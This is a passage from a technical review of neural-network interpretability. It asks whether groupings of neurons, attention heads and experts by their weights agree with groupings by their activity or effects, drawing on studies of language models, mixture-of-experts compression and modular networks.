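Ablating neurons in Mistral sometimes reduced accuracy more on other text than on the text the neurons were selected for. Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons for each kind of text until accuracy on that text fell by about 20 per cent. When they removed the neurons selected for philosophy papers, accuracy on transcripts from the European Parliament fell to 44 per cent of its original level. Removing the neurons selected for the transcripts reduced it only to 78 per cent. Neurons that are unusually active on one kind of text can evidently matter more for another, so weight clusters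 could closely match the neurons' activity without matching their effects.

### Direct agreement scores

None of these four comparisons gives an adjusted Rand index, or any similar score, between a complete weight partition and a complete functional one. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) do use such a score in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, but for small networks that they trained to be modular. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and learned by trial and error to steer an agent around a grid. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalized longer connections more heavily. During training, they also swapped neurons' positions to shorten the strong connections. As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules that each controlled movement along one axis of the grid.

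Soligo and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on the weight graph and on a graph of correlations between activations, and computed the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions. They then merged neighbouring weight modules whenever this raised the sum of the adjusted Rand index and the average share of a module's weight that stays inside it. Merging increased the index by 33.7 per cent on average across all penalty strengths.

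Because merging can only make groups coarser, much of the original mismatch came from how finely the network was divided rather than from which neurons belong together. This is some evidence that wiring and activity agree, but the merging procedure was designed to increase the index, so the increase is not an independent test. The percentage also doesn't determine the level of agreement, since a rise of a third could take the index from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8.

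The trend also depended on the clustering algorithm. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, Soligo and colleagues found that the index rose steadily with the penalty when they left the input neurons out of the first round of clustering and assigned them to modules afterwards. With standard Louvain as the starting point, the index peaked at a moderate penalty and then fell. They also consider the index less reliable when the penalty is weak, because the correlation partitions are then less clear. However, weakly penalized networks are the ones most like networks not trained to be modular.

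*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) scores a single partition on both graphs. It uses the recurrent networks described earlier, which were trained to keep the activity of two preset groups of neurons as independent as possible. In a task that required the network to remember two separate bits, the preset groups had an average modularity of 0.30 on the correlation graph, compared with −0.02 in networks trained without this extra goal. The wiring also separated to some extent. The groups' output weights favoured different bits, with an average score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete separation).

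Tomoda and colleagues found that, during training, the groups of neurons separated in their correlations before they separated in their weights. In networks like these, the measured agreement between connections and function therefore depends partly on how long the network has trained.

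## The same comparison for attention heads and expert blocks

Large language models have so many neurons that researchers often compare bigger units instead, such as attention heads or expert blocks. Each unit contains several weight matrices, so there are several ways to measure how strongly two units are connected or how similar their weights are.

### What attention heads read and write

A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its results to them, so later layers can use any earlier layer's results. In GPT-2 Small, each list has 768 numbers.

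The product of an attention head's query and key matrices, $W_{QK}$, determines which tokens the head takes information from. The product of its value and output matrices, $W_{OV}$, determines what information it takes and how it adds this to the residual stream.

Li and colleagues use these products to define the structural connectivity between an earlier head $A$ and a later head $B$. What $A$ writes can affect $B$'s queries, keys or values, so there are three terms:

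$$\text{SC}(A \to B) = \|W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\|_F + \|W_{OV}^A (W_{QK}^B)^{\top}\|_F + \|W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each term is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to. Doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights changes neither the head's behaviour nor this measure, so the measure avoids one problem with the weight graphs of ReLU networks. But it shows only what the weights allow, not what happens on real text, and it ignores the feed-forward layers between the heads.

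To measure functional connectivity, Li and colleagues record the size of the vector that each head adds to the stream at each token, then correlate these sizes across a large sample of text. Two heads count as linked if they add large vectors at the same tokens, even if the vectors are unrelated. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) keeps more information by comparing the heads' query vectors instead of a single number per head.

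Heads can also be active together just because they read the same stream. Li and colleagues correct for this by predicting each head's output size from the size of the stream at that token, then correlating the prediction errors. But one number per token cannot capture everything that heads share, and correlations within layers remained strong after the correction.

### How closely activity follows wiring

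Li and colleagues call the correlation between these two measures the coupling coefficient, or kappa. It is the comparison of links described earlier. It covers only pairs of heads in different layers and does not compare partitions. They calculated it for three models and for the early, middle and late thirds of the layers. A dash marks a value they don't state.

| Model | Whole model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
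|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |

Even the highest value, 0.40, means that structural connectivity accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in functional connectivity. The whole-model values are also misleading on their own. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, but each third of the model contains only 864 of them. If the value for each third covers only the pairs within it, nearly three quarters of all pairs affect only the whole-model value. Structural connectivity also varies with depth, which can hide a relationship that holds among heads at similar depths.

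GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, and Li and colleagues ran them on the same text. They attribute the different kappa profiles mainly to training. That is plausible, but the models also encode token positions differently, and with only one model of each kind, we can't tell how much kappa varies between training runs.

A low kappa may also be partly due to how structure is measured. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tested the composition score, which divides norms like those above by the sizes of the two matrices. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small by this score and checked whether the 36 heads with known roles came near the top. The ranking scored 0.265 out of a maximum of 1, while a random ranking would score about 0.25, because 36 is a quarter of the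 model's 144 heads.

Their alternative, the projection kernel, got 0.395. It ignores the sizes of the weights and measures how much the space of directions that one head writes to overlaps with the space that the other reads from:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of each space, 64 in GPT-2 Small, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two spaces. The kernel is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical.

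Across all pairs, the two measures' rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair could qualify by scoring high on just one measure. But strong links most affect how a graph divides into groups, so two reasonable measures of wiring could group the same heads differently.

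### Heads that share weights

Llama-3.1-8B offers a more direct test because its designers built in some of the structure. It has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and the heads in each layer are divided into groups of four. Heads in a group share key and value matrices, but each has its own query and output matrices. Before collecting any data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have similar incoming connections and correlated activity, and would tend to fall into the same clusters.

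All three predictions held. Within a group, the similarity of incoming connections was above 0.99 for the key and value pathways, which is practically guaranteed because the heads share those matrices. For queries, which the heads don't share, it was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. The average size of the correlation between two heads' activity was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. When Li and colleagues clustered the heads by activity, an average of 79.5 per cent of each group's heads fell into the same cluster, or about 3.2 heads out of four. Shuffling the heads within each layer gave 68.5 per cent, or about 2.7 out of four.

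Wiring and activity agree here, but kappa can't detect it because heads in the same layer are similarly connected rather than strongly connected. The agreement may not come from training. Heads with the same value matrix extract the same information from any token they attend to, so their activity might be correlated even with random weights. Li and colleagues report a random-weight comparison only for GPT-2 Small.

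In that comparison, the clusters' normalized mutual information with the known roles was 0.05 for random weights and 0.41 for the trained model. Purity was 0.70 for random weights and 0.85 for the trained model. Correcting for shared input lowered the trained model's scores slightly, to 0.37 and 0.81. So the trained model's clusters contain information about roles that comes from learned weights.

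Depth may explain some of this match. Heads with certain roles tend to be in certain layers, and activity correlates strongly within layers, so clusters that followed the layers would partly match the roles. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that heads in the same layer of BERT, an earlier language model, often have similar attention patterns. Shuffling the role labels only within layers, as Li and colleagues did with the heads of Llama, would have been a stricter test than shuffling them among all the labelled heads.

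### Experts that run together

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual feed-forward layer with many smaller networks called experts. A learned linear map called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) presents a model with 64 experts in each layer, eight of which run per token. These experts are part of the model's design from the start, unlike those that MoEfication makes by clustering a trained model's neurons.

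A typical expert computes

$$E(x) = \left(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})\right)W_{\text{down}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector. As in the gated layers described earlier, the gate matrix controls how much of the up matrix's result gets through. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two results neuron by neuron, and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The down matrix then turns the neurons' values into the expert's output.

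Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, asked whether experts that run on the same tokens also have similar weights. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and measured co-activation with normalized pointwise mutual information. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which expert $i$ runs, and $p_{ij}$ the share on which experts $i$ and $j$ both run, then

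$$\text{NPMI}_{ij} = \frac{\log\left(p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)\right)}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

This is 0 if the experts run independently and 1 if they always run together. If two experts each run on 10 per cent of tokens and both run on 5 per cent, it is about 0.54. Dividing by $p_i p_j$ corrects for some experts running much more often than others. In the layers measured, the busiest 64 experts handled 94.5 per cent of the work, and without this correction they would seem co-activated with almost every other expert.

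The table shows how co-activation correlated with the cosine similarity of each type of weight matrix, across all pairs of experts in a layer.

| Layer | Gate | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.017 | −0.026 |
| 11 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 23 | 0.133 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| 35 | 0.178 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| 47 | 0.195 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The gate correlations are statistically clear but small, and the highest accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in co-activation. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that experts that run together respond to similar contexts but compute different things. This would explain the results, because such experts learn from many of the same tokens and their gates have to detect patterns in those tokens, while the up and down matrices can process what the gates let through differently.

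But the same pattern could arise because the comparison depends on the order of each expert's neurons, which is arbitrary. Suppose one expert has two neurons with up weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The experts compute the same function, but the cosine similarity of their up matrices is 0. Chakrabarti and colleagues reorder neurons to match when they compress experts, but they don't describe doing so for these correlations.

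Signs also make the up and down matrices hard to compare. Reversing the signs of a neuron's up and down weights together leaves the expert's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing the signs of its gate weights generally changes the output. If most of an expert's gate neurons lean towards the tokens it usually receives, a comparison of gate matrices can detect this whatever the order of the neurons. A similar lean in the up or down weights could cancel out, because each neuron's sign is arbitrary. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that experts running together do different work.

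Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out the router's weights, which directly determine which experts run together. Comparing those weights might show a much closer match between wiring and co-activation.

Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, compared experts' outputs directly in a small model. Each layer had eight experts, two of which ran on each token. The average squared cosine similarity was about 0.0005 between the experts' up matrices, but 0.57 between the outputs of the two experts that ran on the same token. So experts with apparently unrelated weights produced quite similar outputs.

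Part of the reason is mathematical. If we write two matrices as long lists of numbers, the lists are perpendicular whenever the trace of $W_1^{\top}W_2$ is zero. The similarity of the outputs depends on $x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2x$, which can still be large. For example,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

have a similarity of 0 as lists. But they give identical outputs for the input (1, 0) and opposite outputs for (0, 1), so which inputs the experts receive makes all the difference.

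The ratio Kim emphasizes, with outputs overlapping about a thousand times as much as weights, exaggerates the gap because longer random vectors overlap less. Each up matrix has about a million entries, so two random ones would have an average squared similarity of about 0.000001, and the observed weight overlap is over 500 times that. The outputs have 512 entries, and their overlap is about 300 times what random vectors would give. Kim also varied a penalty meant to push the experts' weights apart and found no significant correlation between weight overlap and output overlap. With only seven settings, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.86 to 0.59, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

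Measures of function can mislead in the same way. *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) describes each of the 256 experts in each layer of a Qwen model with 14 numbers, which record the types of reasoning step and the stages of a solution in which the expert is active. The average similarity between experts was above 0.886 in every layer. But the 14 numbers are all shares, which can't be negative, so even quite different experts tend to look alike. They are also too coarse to show what an expert computes.

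### Which grouping compresses a model better?

Chakrabarti and colleagues used both kinds of similarity to shrink two models. They clustered the experts in each layer and kept the most-used expert in each cluster unchanged. They stored every other expert as a small correction to the most-used one in its cluster, which removed about half of the expert parameters. In another version, they clustered by weights and kept eight more experts per layer unchanged.

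| Model | Version | Perplexity | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Original | 8.50 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 79.4 |
| | Weights | 12.36 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 55.5 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| | Co-activation | 12.20 | 54.1 | 37.1 | 52.6 | 68.4 | 75.3 |
| | Weights, eight protected | 11.79 | 53.7 | 41.1 | 55.7 | 71.0 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-4 | Original | 7.15 | 74.3 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 82.2 |
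| | Weights | 13.50 | 26.3 | 36.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| | Co-activation | 14.42 | 50.1 | 42.7 | 55.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| | Weights, eight protected | 14.66 | 51.1 | 45.2 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent. MMLU and ARC-C test knowledge and reasoning, and the last three mostly test common sense.

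Clustering by co-activation was much better on MMLU, where the weight-clustered Gemma model did hardly better than guessing among four answers. Clustering by weights was better on all three common-sense tests in both models. (The Gemma results for HellaSwag are suspect, since a compressed model beat the original by 11 points.)

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that the versions based on routing perform better, but the results of the protected version cast doubt on this. Keeping eight more experts exact nearly closed the gap on MMLU for Qwen3 and more than closed it for Gemma. Much of the advantage of co-activation may therefore come from which experts stay exact rather than from better groups. As with the neuron clusters, this comparison covers quality, not which experts each group contains.

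Experts can also be clustered by their average outputs on a sample of text, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering*. They argue that router scores depend too much on the dataset, and that weights are redundant and take a lot of computation to compare. In tests by Chakrabarti and colleagues, this method scored higher on MMLU than one that groups experts by router scores, at 43.3 against 24.7 for Qwen3 and 35.6 against 27.8 for Gemma. For Gemma, though, its perplexity was much worse, at 25.2 against 14.9. The two methods also use different clustering procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

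### Communities of modules and human skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) asked whether a model's parts group the way psychologists group mental skills. Their units, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix or the up matrix of one layer. They studied Llama 2 and two related chat models.

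They linked skills to modules through datasets:

1. They listed 53 skills from cognitive science, in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition.
2. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had GPT-3.5, an older language model, name the skills that each question requires.
3. For each dataset, they pruned the model by removing the weights that seemed to matter least for it. A module's importance was the share of its weights that survived, scaled down if pruning changed the model's accuracy.
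4. They multiplied each skill's count in a dataset by each module's importance for that dataset, and added up the products over all the datasets.

This gave every skill a list of modules and every module a list of skills. Two skills have a strong link if they depend on the same modules, and two modules have a strong link if they matter for the same skills. Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain on both networks. The links between modules come from estimated effects on the loss, so the module communities are an effect-based partition. The study doesn't compare them with a partition based on connections between modules.

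The communities of skills hardly matched the four human categories. The adjusted Rand index for these two groupings of skills stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every amount of pruning. This index does not compare groupings of modules. The module communities did differ significantly from one another in their mix of skills.

The human categories are probably not a fair test. GPT-3.5 guessed which skills each question requires, and nothing shows that the models use those skills to answer it. The list includes echoic memory (brief memory for sounds) and auditory processing speed, which make little sense for a model that reads text. The method can also link skills regardless of what happens inside the model. If GPT-3.5 names both reading and reasoning for most questions, the two skills will have similar counts in every dataset and will end up with similar modules. Psychologists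 still put them in different categories, because they group skills by kind and not by how often a test question needs both. The units are also coarse, so the method would treat two skills as sharing a module even if they depended on entirely different neurons in the same matrix.

Bhandari and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the four categories. They further trained only one community's modules on datasets that matched its mix of skills. This gave no better accuracy than training a random set of the same size, and training all the modules worked best. This is better evidence against strict specialisation, though the random modules came from only one or two layers away and were the same type as those they replaced. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, this comparison could miss real specialisation.

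Labels that describe the text itself involve less guesswork. Muennighoff and colleagues counted how often tokens from each source went to each expert in OLMoE. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, and others specialised in words for family members or places. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, the same count showed little specialisation by source. Since the results differed between the two models, the count can evidently detect specialisation when it is there. The skill categories scored near zero for every model that Bhandari and colleagues tried, so there is no similar evidence that they can detect it.

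## What happens to function when connections are modular by design

Comparing groupings in trained networks can't show whether wiring shapes function, because training produces both at once. Some researchers have therefore fixed the pattern of connections in advance, or pushed training towards a chosen pattern, and then measured what each part of the network does.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

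Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a recurrent network from two modules of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own module, and a chosen fraction $p$ of the possible connections runs from each module to the other. Each module receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network has to report the first digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise, so the answer for a 0 and a 3 is 3.

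The task divides very neatly into two parts. A network can do it if each module recognises its own digit and passes on only one bit, whether that digit is odd or even.

The modules are known from the start, so no clustering is needed, and the modularity score depends only on $p$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 when every neuron connects to every other. For two equal modules, it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the last connections between them disappear.

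Béna and Goodman measured how strongly each module was linked to each digit in three ways:

- **Bottleneck.** They passed each module's output through five neurons. After training, they froze the network and retrained only the connections from these five neurons to the output, to see how well the module's output could identify each digit.
- **Weight mask.** They searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognise one digit when the other weights are set to zero, then counted how many of these were in each module.
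- **Correlation.** They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

If $M_{\text{own}}$ is a module's result for its own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ its result for the other module's digit, its specialisation is

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

For example, a module scores 0.81 if its output identifies its own digit 95 per cent of the time and the other digit 10 per cent of the time, which is chance level. If the output instead identifies the other digit 80 per cent of the time, the score drops to 0.09.

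| $p$ | Connections in each direction | $Q$ | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none on any measure |
| 0.11 | about 1,100 | 0.40 | Weight-mask score starts to rise substantially |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | Bottleneck and correlation scores start to rise |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 | Highest on all three measures |

Structural modularity is therefore not sufficient for specialisation, even on a task designed for it. The threshold of 0.49 out of 0.5 is less strange than it seems, because a hundred connections between modules can carry far more than the one bit the task requires. Reducing those 100 connections to one hardly changes $Q$, which compares them with the thousands of connections inside each module, but it greatly reduces the amount of information that can pass. The number of connections between modules is probably more informative than $Q$ for questions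 about function.

The bottleneck measure is also limited because a newly trained readout can decode information about the other digit that the original network never used. A low score therefore shows that the information is mixed, but not that the modules perform the same function.

### Task structure, resources and time

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per module, just enough to do the task. They replaced the weight masks with an ablation measure. They trained a new readout to recognise the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit.

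Specialisation was again weak at $Q$ above 0.4, which means up to about 69 connections in each direction for modules of this size. All three measures rose sharply only near the maximum. The ablation result strengthens the finding, although it concerns the new readout's accuracy rather than the network's performance on its original task.

Specialisation depended on the task. When the two digits were usually the same, the modules did not specialise, because recognising one digit revealed a lot about the other. When the modules received letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set, they specialised more.

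Scarce resources also encouraged specialisation. The number of connections between the modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, and the modules specialised when one alone was too small to recognise both digits. Even then, they specialised less than modules with separate inputs.

The design of the outputs also affected specialisation. In some networks each module had its own output, and the more confident output determined the answer. One module often ended up making all the decisions, so it had to identify both digits and counted as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and providing context are also different functions, but that their measures do not detect this difference.

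Specialisation also changed while a network was processing its inputs. With fixed images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noise that changed at every step, it kept falling because the modules always had new information to exchange. In a further test, where the digits appeared at random times, both modules became specialised on whichever digit was visible alone, including the module meant for the other digit. A partition based on activity averaged over the whole run would miss these changes.

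These networks are small, and Béna and Goodman measured only the two modules they had built. They acknowledge that some functional groups might include neurons from both modules.

### Training networks to be clusterable

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, encouraged modular wiring in more familiar networks. (Filan and colleagues had earlier trained MLPs to have low normalized cuts, with little loss of accuracy.) Their measure applies to a single weight matrix $W$. They divide both the neurons it reads from and the neurons it feeds into $k$ clusters, and compute

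$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

This is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. With equal clusters, chance is $1/k$.

Ordinary training produces little modular structure. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored about 0.6 for two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70M, a small language model, also scored 0.60 for two clusters, and its scores for four or more clusters were within about 0.01 of chance.

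Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards a high $C$. They divided the neurons into four equal blocks in their existing order, without first searching for the best clusters. This is harmless in a new network, where the neurons of a layer are interchangeable. It is more questionable in the already trained language models, because arbitrary blocks may cut across existing groups.

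The wiring was easy to change. After two passes of further training, Pythia's score was 0.98 for two clusters and 0.97 for four. A one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) did the task perfectly with completely clusterable weights, and it seemed to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

Golechha and colleagues then switched off each cluster in turn to see whether it was necessary, and all the clusters except one to see whether that one was sufficient.

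In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and others were important for other classes. But the clusters of a network trained without the extra term specialised in much the same way, so the result for trucks is not good evidence that modular wiring created a truck module.

The language models specialised less. Gemma-1B, further trained on chemistry questions, hardly specialised by question type with or without the extra term, and the modular version performed worse. Modular and ordinary versions of Pythia behaved similarly when clusters were switched off.

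The GPT-2 result is unclear because the paper gives opposite interpretations of the same chart. According to the main text, only one or two clusters of the modular model could predict most samples alone, whereas three or four clusters of the ordinary model often could. According to an appendix, the chart counts the clusters that fail, which would mean that the modular model's clusters were more self-sufficient. A separate test contradicts the appendix. When only one cluster was active in one layer, the modular model got 80 per cent of samples wrong, more than the ordinary model.

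Circuits did change. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, and Golechha and colleagues found one for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference. The ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average. The extra training term cannot have caused this just by removing connections between clusters, since these are only about 1 per cent of the network's parameters. (The paper gives 0.37 per cent, but a layer of 64 by 64 weights in four clusters has 3,072 such connections, not 1,024.)

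#### Why a clusterable matrix may not separate functions

A high $C$ in one matrix does not keep information apart in the rest of the network. Suppose a layer without ReLUs receives

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and passes the two numbers on through separate connections, so that its matrix has $C = 1$. The next layer computes $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2$, which gives back $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two clusters share no connections, but each carries information about both inputs, and ablating either one damages both outputs. Golechha and colleagues note that their method could be extended to modules several layers deep if the clusters of successive matrices matched.

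Squaring the weights also makes the clusters look more separate than they are by total absolute weight. Pythia's score of 0.97 for four clusters could mean that each weight between clusters is about 11 per cent as large as a weight inside one. There are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them, so those between clusters would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight. The experiments with two digits suggest that even a few remaining connections can matter.

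### Readable circuits in very sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the total number of connections instead of dividing the network into modules. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

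They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

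The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The whole model made these errors, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This correct prediction is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description of what each neuron does would be.

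These circuits, however, are not modules in the sense of densely connected groups. The two neurons and two attention channels mainly responsible for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which belong to the circuit. A method that looks for groups with few outside connections would be unlikely to pick them out. Gao and colleagues found the circuit by starting from a task and ablating everything else, so their results show that sparse wiring makes functions easier to find but don't show that clustering by weights would find them.

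*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the computations the model performs. This can happen because fixing most of a model's units at their average activations can create conditions that never occur when the model runs normally.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights rather than from a task. They ablated single weights and had a language model write a rule describing where in a text each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. On new text, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably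 passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no simple description.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026).

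### Separate modules for separate directions

Soligo and colleagues did get modules with distinct functions in their grid-steering networks. They penalized long connections, extending a method that Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) developed in *Seeing is Believing* to make networks more modular. Standard training doesn't favor placing neurons near the ones they work with, because the order of neurons within a layer makes no difference. Giving the neurons positions and penalizing distance does favor it.

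The table shows two measures at each penalty strength, averaged over three environments. Isolation is the average share of a module's weight that stays inside it, and the adjusted Rand index measures how closely the weight and correlation partitions agree.

| Penalty | Isolation before merging | Adjusted Rand before merging | Isolation after merging | Adjusted Rand after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
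| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Merging aims to raise the index, so the values before merging are the fairer test. On those values, agreement rises from slight to moderate as the modules separate. The full results also show that the 33.7 per cent increase from merging, mentioned earlier, is in percentage points. With standard Louvain, merging roughly doubled the average index, from 0.31 to 0.65.

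Isolation alone did not guarantee agreement. One version of the penalty exempted connections between neurons directly in line with each other. The resulting modules were highly isolated, but the index never exceeded 0.3. This may be because the exempt connections allow several parallel paths to carry much the same information, which would make the paths separate in the weights but similar in their activity.

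To test the modules' effects, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50. In a strongly penalized network that had to reach the correct key, disabling one module reduced up and down moves from 51 to 2 per cent of all moves, and disabling the other reduced left and right moves from 49 to 3 per cent. With a weaker penalty, disabling one module had a similar effect, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves only from 50 to 28 per cent.

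Part of this effect is built in, because a module that contains the output neurons for up and down will suppress those moves when its parameters are large and negative. The results from the obstacle-avoidance environments are more informative. The remaining moves did not lead to failure more often there, so the other modules could still make sensible decisions.

The separation lowered the average success rate. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the rate fell by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task.

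### Why the experiments gave different results

One difference is how completely the wiring separates the modules. With a strong penalty, some of the grid-steering networks split into pathways with no connections between them, much like the two-digit networks with only one connection in each direction. At weaker settings, wiring and function matched poorly in both experiments. The clusterable language models may have had very little weight between clusters in the relevant matrices, but the other layers could still mix information from different clusters.

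The tasks also differ in how easily they divide. Moving left or right depends mainly on horizontal positions, and moving up or down on vertical ones. The only information both modules needed was which key was the target, and it remained shared at every penalty strength. Predicting Wikipedia text has no obvious division into four parts, and different types of chemistry question may draw on much of the same knowledge. Béna and Goodman's results with related digits suggest that separate wiring does little to separate functions when the tasks overlap.

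The tests of function also differ, which probably explains why sparse transformers seem so much more successful than clusterable networks. Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits, and the clusterable CIFAR-10 network also did better than its control on that test. It did no better than its control when tested for whether whole clusters specialise, a test Gao and colleagues did not run. A network can have small circuits without specialised clusters, because a small circuit can still draw its neurons from every cluster.

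## Why the groupings come apart

Some of the disagreement between groupings comes from the clustering procedure and would appear even if wiring and function matched perfectly. The rest comes from the network itself, because a unit's connections, responses and effects are different quantities. This section covers the procedure first because researchers have to rule it out as a cause before they can conclude anything about the network.

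### One graph, many good partitions

A search for the highest modularity $Q$ returns one partition, but most graphs have many others that score almost as well. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) explain why in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*. Suppose a graph has $k$ groups of equal total degree with few connections between them. Merging two of the groups lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Merging five separate pairs therefore lowers $Q$ by at most 0.025, when the best possible score is about 0.95.

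Two searches could easily stop at different partitions of this kind. If each search merges five pairs from the same 20 large, equal-sized groups, and they have no merged pair in common, the adjusted Rand index between their partitions is about 0.64. With $k$ groups, there are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to merge connected groups, which is more than half a million for 20. The best partition is therefore harder to find when a network divides more clearly into many groups.

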